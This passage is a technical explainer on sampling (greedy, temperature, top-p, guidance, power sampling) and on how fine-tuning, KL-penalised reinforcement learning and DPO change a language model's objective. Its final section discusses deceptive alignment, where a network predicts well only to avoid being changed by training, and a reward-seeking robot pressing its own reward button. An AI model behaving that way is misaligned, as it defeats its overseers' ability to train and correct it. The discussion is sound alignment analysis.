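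They illustrate this with the star-shaped graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan. Suppose that in the training data the writer takes the correct arm 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. There are five arms, and the model cannot tell which is correct, so the maximum likelihood prediction gives each arm 14% and returning to the start 30%. These probabilities are sensible given the model's uncertainty, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable choice, so it returns to the start every time and loops endlessly. Plain sampling would eventually leave the start.

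Sampling with more randomness largely removed the loops in the real models, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than the model they learned from. Several instruction-tuned models without long reasoning looped very little. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of what models wrote without a set topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

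Greedy decoding is still common. Iyer and colleagues mention that Google used it in its report on the Gemini models. It is a reasonable choice for tests with short answers, where the mode is often representative.

### The most probable images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for high-density images by changing the sampler. They ran the usual sampler down to a chosen noise level, then stopped adding noise but kept the score term at full strength, so the image moved towards higher density.

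This method finds the exact mode only if the data follow a Gaussian distribution, but it still worked well as a search for high-likelihood images. For each result on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples continued from the same noisy image had a higher likelihood.

When the change was made under heavy noise, the search led to blank images. Under moderate noise it led to cartoon-like drawings, and under light noise to blurred photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling practically never returns such images, just as a biased coin practically never gives 100 heads in 100 tosses.

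Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. The model's log-likelihood also had a 97% correlation with how far a standard file format could compress the image. That figure probably overstates the connection in ordinary photographs, because the test set contained photographs at seven levels of blur, including none. The models were several years old, but Fukiage (2026) found similar results for blurred pictures in models that work directly on pixels.

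### Temperature and truncation

Most samplers neither draw from the model's exact distribution nor search for its mode. They change the probabilities first and then draw at random. The commonest adjustment is temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

q_T(v) = q(v)^(1/T) / Σ q(u)^(1/T)

Here v is a token and the sum runs over all tokens u. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already probable, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

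Truncation removes improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Top-p sampling may keep one or two tokens after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with".

The ten-letter model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows what these adjustments do:

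| Sampler | A | B | C | Bits per output letter, scored by the model | Bits per training letter, scored by the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Temperature near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | infinite |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.07 | infinite |

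At a temperature of 0.5, the model assigns higher probability to the outputs, but the sampler assigns lower probability to the training letters. The last column shows the training loss of the distribution that the system samples from. The unadjusted model has the lowest possible loss, so every adjustment raises it. A sampler that can never produce a C has an infinite loss, even though its output may be more useful.

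One reason to adjust the probabilities is that a real model's distribution is inaccurate. Likelihood training hardly penalises a model for giving nonsense a little probability, and a large vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens at any point. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example in which these tokens together have 3% of the probability. The chance of sampling 500 tokens without picking any of them is then about one in four million.

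If GPT-2 had matched human writing exactly, its samples would have had the same perplexity as human text, but theirs was 22.73 and that of human text was 12.38. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 reduced the samples' perplexity to 13.13, and only 0.36% of the passages ended in repetition.

Holtzman and colleagues also measured quality and variety together, using a classifier to distinguish generated text from human text. Top-p sampling scored 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67, where higher is better. Top-k sampling with 640 tokens scored 0.94, so adapting the cutoff to the context gained little over a well-chosen fixed cutoff. The measure uses probabilities, most of which truncation had set to zero, so the researchers mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in before scoring.

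### Guidance in image generators

Image generators that take a text prompt often use classifier-free guidance. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Classifier-free guidance starts with the model's estimate without the prompt and adds w times the difference between its estimates with and without the prompt. When w is 1, the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, setting w to 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. Raising w above 1 makes the pictures match the prompt more clearly but vary less.

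Marion and Wu mention guidance as a standard technique that improves how images look while lowering the likelihood. But Karczewski and colleagues cite work by Karras and others that attributes the success of guidance to avoiding low-likelihood images. The temperature table shows how both can be true. An adjusted sampler can produce images that are more probable under the original model while giving less probability to the real images in a test set. Karczewski and colleagues add that good samplers must also avoid images of extremely high likelihood.

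### Sharpening each token and sharpening the whole answer

Low temperature can make a base model much better at mathematics. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether it helps more to sharpen the distribution over complete answers. They raised the probability of each whole answer x to a power α and rescaled:

q_α(x) = q(x)^α / Z

Z is the total over all possible answers. With α = 4, their usual setting, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

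It is easy to think that a temperature of ¼ at every token does the same thing. The model with three two-token sequences shows that it doesn't:

| Sequence | Original probability | Each token sharpened | Whole sequence sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| BA | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| BB | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to one sequence beginning with A and 0.3 to each of two sequences beginning with B. Sharpening each token's distribution by raising its probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising makes the A sequence the least probable of the three, because the first step compares A's 0.4 with B's total of 0.6. Sharpening the distribution over whole sequences raises 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the fourth power before adding the two B sequences together. This makes A more probable as a first token, because all its probability lies on one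 continuation.

Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning. A poor step can look probable because it has many possible continuations, each unlikely, while a good step may have one likely continuation. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), describes the difference in terms of normalisation. Temperature rescales probabilities separately at each token, whereas the other method rescales them once over all complete sequences.

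Nobody can compute that second total, so Karan and Du used a method of repeated proposals. The program picks a random point in the current answer, generates a new ending from there and compares the two versions. It always accepts the new one if the ratio

(q(new)^α × chance of proposing the old) / (q(old)^α × chance of proposing the new)

is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. Z cancels out. After enough proposals, the answers follow the sharpened distribution. Their version used ten proposals for each block of 192 tokens, and they estimate that it generated about nine times as many tokens as normal.

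The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and HumanEval tests programming. The last column gives results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole answers sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
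|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Changing the sampler, without any training, raised accuracy by 11 to 52 percentage points in these cases. Low temperature alone accounts for most of each gain. Karan and Du also found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and lower at larger values, so higher likelihood did not always mean higher accuracy.

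Later methods are designed to sample from the same distribution with less computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. It reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that power sampling methods reach the sharpened distribution. They ran Power-SMC with 64 partial answers. Within 64 tokens, about eight of the partial answers had nearly all the weight, and the final answers came from only six different beginnings.

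A cruder method keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens and copies them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. On GPQA it did worse than Power-SMC, but generating several complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting probable answers, not from sampling the sharpened distribution accurately.

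Talwar and colleagues tested the sharpened distribution directly by training models to imitate it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen trained this way scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried. The base model's answers became far too short to use. Every additional token lowers an answer's probability, and sharpening magnifies this bias towards short answers, which also produced empty translations in 2019. The training minimised a reverse KL divergence, and a model trained that way can miss parts of its target distribution. The collapse therefore shows that short answers have a lot of weight in the sharpened distribution, but not how much.

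The faster samplers avoided the collapse because they did not reach their target, much as beam search gave good translations because it failed to find the mode. Sharpening can also fail when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) cites evidence that a model's repeated answers to the same question can agree and still be wrong.

People choose these settings by criteria other than likelihood. Holtzman and colleagues looked for output that resembled human writing, while Karan and Du chose the value of α that gave the most correct answers. A system's output therefore depends on both the trained model and a sampler that is not part of the training objective. With the same parameters, GPT-2 ended 74% of its passages in repetition under one sampler and 0.2% under another.

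## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the objective

A sampler can only adjust the distribution that training produced. Post-training changes the distribution itself, because the best prediction of a text is often not the best answer for a user. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model of human text should capture the misconception, but an assistant should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

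### Likelihood on chosen demonstrations

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations (good responses that people have written or selected) using the same next-token loss as pre-training. This is still maximum likelihood. The only change is that the training distribution f now puts all its weight on the demonstrations. If none of them asserts the misconception, the best-fitting model won't assert it on those prompts either.

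The logarithm may no longer be the best choice at this stage. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with other losses of the form

(1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability that the model gave to the observed token. As α approaches zero, this becomes −log p. When α is 1, it is 1 − p, so training maximises the average probability of the observed tokens. In the ten-letter example, that score favoured a model that always produces A.

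The two losses differ most on tokens that the model gives low probability. If an observed token has probability p, the log loss pushes its score up by 1 − p, as in pre-training. The average-probability loss pushes it up by p(1 − p), which is a hundred times less when p is 0.01. A model trained with the average-probability loss therefore learns almost nothing from tokens that it gives very low probability.

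The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The mathematics figures are averages over five tests, and the medical figures are averages over ten. The puzzles are about letters drawn with text characters.

| Model and subject | Before | Log-likelihood | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
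| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the models already predicted the demonstrations before fine-tuning. The larger mathematics model gave the tokens of the mathematics demonstrations an average probability of 0.81. The average was about 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles. A demonstration can run to thousands of tokens, and some of the unlikely ones are mistakes or one writer's habits, so a capable model does better if it isn't trained to reproduce them. In the puzzle demonstrations nearly every token was unlikely, so a loss that ignores unlikely tokens left almost nothing to learn from.

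The problem came from low-probability tokens rather than the logarithm itself. Training the smaller mathematics model with the ordinary loss, but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2, gave a score of 32.04, almost as high as with the alternative loss. With all tokens included, ordinary fine-tuning made this model worse on three of the five tests. These tests count correct answers, which a model can gain by concentrating its probability, so the results don't show that the alternative loss gives a better model of mathematical writing.

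### Scoring the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, because the model trains on its own answers. Each response y to a prompt x receives a reward r(x, y), and training raises the average reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number or running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) associates verifiable rewards with tasks that require factual correctness.

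The basic reinforcement learning update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log q(y | x) and averages over the model's own responses. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each update is a step of maximum likelihood training on the correct answers the model has just produced. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares this with STaR, an older method that discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest with the next-token loss. Many algorithms also subtract an average from the rewards, so wrong answers become less probable. The resemblance to likelihood training holds only for a single step, because the training examples change as the model changes, leaving no fixed collection of text for it to match.

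If training only maximised reward, the best model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite cases where reward training made output repetitive or less fluent in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

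The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model q₀, which is normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced:

J(q) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(q, q₀)

The average is over the new model's outputs, so this is a reverse KL divergence. The positive number β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

It takes only a few lines to find the distribution that maximises J. For a single prompt, leaving out x,

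J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log (q(y) / q₀(y))

Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

q\*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, q\*)

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals q\*. The best model is therefore the earlier distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.)

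Suppose there are three possible answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second earns a reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the second probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, which gives 0.70, 1.48 and 0.10. Dividing by their total of 2.28 gives the middle row of the table:

| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward | KL from earlier model (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
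| Earlier model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Optimum | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Always answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Leaving the model unchanged scores almost the same as always giving the rewarded answer. The two unrewarded answers keep their seven-to-one ratio. With β at 0.1, the second answer would have more than 99.9% of the probability. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

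### Reading the reward as evidence

In Bayesian inference, we multiply a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescale. The formula for q\* has the same form, with q₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as an approximate Bayesian update, and J as an evidence lower bound, the kind of objective used to train variational autoencoders.

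They also argue from empirical results that reward training with the penalty succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Without the penalty, reward training tends to degenerate. A related method that minimises a forward KL obtains results comparable to those with the penalty, even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

This explains the penalty well, but "evidence" is too strong a word. The identity holds for any reward, including one that favours flattery, and exp(r/β) need not be the probability of anything observed. The developer also chooses β, which determines how strongly the supposed evidence counts.

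The identity also describes the optimum, which a training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Training with verifiable rewards sometimes omits the penalty, in which case the optimum described by the identity is not the target.

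### Preferences as data

There is a more literal use of likelihood in the human-feedback method. People compare pairs of answers, and a common model of their choices, the Bradley–Terry model, says that they prefer answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward network learns r by maximum likelihood on these comparisons.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum to give the reward:

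r(y) = β log (q\*(y) / q₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z, because both answers respond to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers a to b becomes

σ(β log (q(a) / q₀(a)) − β log (q(b) / q₀(b)))

and training adjusts the language model to maximise the log of this probability over the recorded comparisons. In the three-answer example, the optimal model predicts that people prefer the second answer to the first 73% of the time, which is σ(1), as a reward difference of 1 requires.

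DPO is maximum likelihood in the strict sense, but it maximises the likelihood of people's choices between answers, and the answers themselves need not become more probable. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 20% to 10% and that of the rejected answer from 70% to 5%, while a third answer rises to 85%. The model now predicts the right choice 73% of the time, up from 50% before training. On this comparison, the DPO loss is nearly the same for a model that gives the preferred answer 65% of the time and one that gives it 10% of the time.

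The likelihood of preferred responses can also fall in real training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses also falls on test data.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone would use the two-stage method if DPO can learn from the same comparisons directly. They prove that both methods produce the same model if optimisation is perfect and the reward network can represent exactly the same reward functions as the language model. The two-stage method also cannot add information, because the reward network learns from the same comparisons and the model's new samples contain no further human judgements.

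They then tested this on summaries of online posts. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward network ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the summaries and preferred those from the two-stage version, contrary to what the theorem would predict.

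Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no improvement, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a simple reward model first narrows the search to language models that do well by a simple standard. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model.

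The theorem therefore shows that the two-stage method has the same goal in principle, but in the experiments the choice of method still affected the resulting model. The evidence for the explanation comes mainly from one kind of task. The argument about information also doesn't apply directly when a program checks every new answer, because each check can add information that wasn't in the original data.

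### Calibration and variety

Unlike the logarithmic score, a reward for correct answers does not favour a model that gives each outcome its true probability. Suppose that, given only the question, A is correct with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A calibrated base model gives the three answers in those proportions and is right 46% of the time. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal model answers A about 97% of the time.

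The model is now right 59% of the time, which most users would prefer. But its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is, and someone who took the 97% as the chance that A is right would be badly misled. Without the penalty, the model would always answer A, because this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Kalai and Vempala expected later training to improve accuracy and worsen calibration in this way. How much calibration a real assistant loses depends on its reward and on how long training continues. A reward that graded stated confidence by a proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to overstate it.

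Diversity can fall for the same reason. If several answers are equally good, the formula for q\* preserves their relative probabilities, but in practice training may reinforce whichever one the model happens to sample. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites work by Zhu and others in which rewarding correct answers reduced diversity and penalising wrong ones preserved it. A penalty lowers the probability of one wrong answer without favouring any particular correct one.

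*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which rewards were given at random. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so q\* equals q₀ and the formula predicts no change. But with a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics became more accurate, while a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards reinforce the answers a model already gives most often, whether or not they are right. With a broad set of prompts, the OLMo model's output instead became more random and its abilities collapsed.

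### New abilities or better access to old ones

Researchers largely agree that training with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. They disagree about whether it also enables the model to solve problems it could not solve before. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its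 trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A trained model can do better than the original on a single attempt but worse over many. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But in 128 attempts the original model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once, while the trained model has no chance of solving it.

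Lucky guesses explain little of the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25. The trained models' solutions were also plausible outputs of the original models. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make sampling more efficient but remain limited to what the original model could already solve. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

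The narrowing does not follow from the KL-regularised objective. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z. The normalising constant Z is an average of factors that are at most exp(1/β), so no correct answer becomes less probable, and pass@k cannot fall for any k on the prompts used in training. The narrowing must come from the training process, from leaving out the penalty, or from changes on some problems carrying over to others.

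Studies from 2026 differ on whether the original model overtakes the one trained with reinforcement learning when both are given many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a gain of 2.1 percentage points with one attempt and a lead for the original model with 64, but it tested only 30 problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that success within 16 attempts stays nearly flat in its larger models and sometimes falls slightly. Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that success rises from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256.

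Bangera and Gupta take these figures as proof that the original model already had the knowledge. The 94.5% figure supports this claim, since that model could solve nearly all the problems. The further rise doesn't support it, but may be too small to mean much. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these did no better late in the model's training than early on. That fits their view, but a model could improve in ways that such classifiers would miss.

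*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) claims, in opposition, that reinforcement learning makes a model better at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions that were absent before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes them 36% of the time. Given 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail before training and succeed after it, so the ability would look new even though the model could already do every step.

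The conclusion also depends on how researchers count successes. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and others counted a success only when both the reasoning and the final answer were correct, and concluded that reinforcement learning does extend reasoning ability.

Clay and colleagues argue that the apparent limit comes from rewards that are given only for complete success. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that produced it 3.5% of the time learned to do so 99.9% of the time, but one that never produced it learned nothing. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem, with these success rates:

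| Starting model | Before | Reward for the final answer only | Reward for intermediate steps too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Deliberately trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that partial credit helps a model learn from rare successes, but weaker evidence that it gives a model new abilities. At 3.9% per attempt, the unmodified model would have a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve it. The model that started at zero learned to earn partial credit but never gave the right answer. The training reward also relied on known steps towards solving that one problem.

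In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) makes the most useful proposal for settling the dispute: the answer depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If it can perform the steps but hardly ever combines them, the difficulty is composition. If it lacks the steps, it must first acquire them in some other way. This agrees with the coverage results of Chen and colleagues and explains why experiments with different models and tasks disagree. But Qu tested the framework only on artificial tasks with three small models, and Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had at most 32 billion parameters. Neither study shows what much longer reinforcement learning does in the largest systems.

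### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

Developers almost never publish how much computation each stage uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the fullest public account, covering Olmo 3, an open family of language models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pre-training and the other shared stages took 1.12 million GPU hours. The preference optimisation and reinforcement learning that followed took another 97,000 GPU hours for the reasoning version, or 8% of its total. The stages specific to the version that follows instructions without long reasoning took 7,100 GPU hours, or 0.6% of that version's total.

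Generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's final stages. The failed runs and trials before the final runs used far more computation than the final runs did, especially in post-training. When these are included, reinforcement learning took roughly a sixth of the GPU time. Morrison and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, the models scored 8 to 13 points higher on tests of following instructions and 5 to 6 points higher on complex reasoning than they had after preference optimisation.

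How best to divide a fixed budget among the stages of training is uncertain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that, for a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 32% as the budget grows. In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training always receives the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result shows how a large company divides its budget.

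### Rewards during pre-training

Researchers have also begun to use reinforcement learning during pre-training, although *LoopRPT* (2026) still describes next-token prediction as the dominant objective there. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning helps models trained on as few as four billion tokens. It also reports benefits from using both objectives at once.

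Some of the new methods still score the model against the corpus. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next token, earning a positive reward if the prediction matches the corpus and nothing otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is proportional to the probability, rather than the log probability, of predicting the observed token. If "cat" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, and the reasoning does not help distinguish the two cases, the model maximises its expected reward by always predicting "cat".

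*RLP* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning by how much it increases the log-likelihood of the next token. If the reasoning raises that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is two bits. Reinforcement learning and likelihood training can therefore be combined, with the model learning to reason in ways that improve its likelihood. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats ordinary cross-entropy as one of a family of reward-based objectives that differ in how strongly they concentrate probability on the observed token.

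*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) departs further from the corpus by having the model read a document, generate the next stretch of text itself, and receive rewards intended to improve safety, factuality and quality. The paper reports strong gains over next-token prediction, both when training from scratch and when continuing to train an existing model. Under this method, a true sentence can receive a higher reward than the false one in the original document, which maximum likelihood training never allows.

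### Likelihood in a deployed assistant

"Trained to predict the next token" describes the first part of the training of an assistant that has been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the form of its output. The assistant still computes a probability for each possible token, but its parameters are no longer the ones that best predict human writing. The rewards used in reinforcement learning can make a response that is common in human writing rare in the assistant's output.

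The earlier model still influences the result, because in the formula for q\*, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities it gave them. If the reward depends only on the final number in a solution, pre-training and the demonstrations still largely determine the wording around it. When rewards differ between answers, an assistant's behaviour depends on both what the developers chose to reward and what people tend to write.

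## Whether the trained model itself pursues likelihood

If any trained model pursues likelihood, the best candidate is a base model, because it has been trained only to maximise likelihood. Developers also train assistants with rewards, which give those models other things they might pursue.

### Selected by a score or pursuing it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so; people chose its shape for that purpose. Training does qualify, because it searches for parameters with a low loss. It may find a network that carries out a search of its own, and the objective of that inner search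 can differ from the loss.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes three ways in which a network with a goal could end up predicting well. Its parameters could contain the goal of accurate prediction. They could contain only a pointer to whatever the training is for, leaving the network to work out what that is as it runs. Or the network could have an unrelated goal and predict well because this keeps training from changing it, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

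Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake. Such a system would reliably choose reward over finishing its task. For example, a reward-seeking robot trained to put rubbish in a bin would press its own reward button whenever it could. Turner thinks training instead strengthens whatever the network was computing when the reward arrived, which for this robot mostly concerns rubbish and bins.

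Turner argues that we can't infer that a trained model will seek reward from the fact that training selects for high reward, which is the usual reason for expecting it to. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that chiefly aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a robot gets its reward only at a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for robots that seek red objects as strongly as for robots that seek reward.

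A single counterexample proves that a system selected for its score doesn't necessarily pursue that score, but it doesn't show that such pursuit is rare. Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a system's actions directly from the reward, without a learned model of what those actions lead to. Critics reply that even these methods could train a network that plans internally, possibly with reward as its goal.

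Turner briefly extends the lesson to loss signals. Part of the case is even stronger for likelihood. A reinforcement learner may stumble on a shortcut, such as the reward button, which training will then reinforce. But in pre-training, a base model outputs only a list of probabilities, and the loss falls only if that list fits the data better.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues, by contrast, that a network with a good model of the world needs very little extra information to specify the goal of predicting the next token, so training can find this goal about as easily as any other. (For the same reason, the paper considers deceptive alignment less likely in such a network than in systems trained to satisfy human preferences, which are much harder to specify.) Further training should also remove rough substitutes, such as a goal of writing grammatically, because they eventually give worse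 predictions.

This is a good reason to think that a base model's goal, if it has one, is prediction, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal. A thermometer gives accurate readings without representing how accurate they are, and a network might likewise predict text accurately without representing how accurate its predictions are.

### What training on fixed text gives credit for

In pre-training, the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, not from its own earlier predictions. The loss therefore doesn't reward a prediction for making later text easier to predict.

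Suppose that 60% of the training texts with a certain opening continue as a conversation, and the other 40% continue as the refrain of a song. The model's loss over the next 100 tokens is 3 bits per token in the conversation and 0.1 bits per token in the refrain. A model that chose its text to minimise its loss would choose the refrain every time.

| Probability given to the refrain | Loss at the fork, in bits | Average loss on the next 100 tokens of training text | Average loss on the next 100 tokens if the model's own choice decided the branch |
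|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 184 | 184 |
| 0.99 | 3.99 | 184 | 13 |

Overstating the refrain's probability adds three bits of loss at the fork and doesn't reduce the loss afterwards, because 60% of the training texts still continue with the conversation. The 171-bit reduction in the last column would occur only if the model wrote the continuation during training and the loss were computed on the result. Pre-training therefore penalises the behaviour expected of a model that pursues likelihood over the long run.

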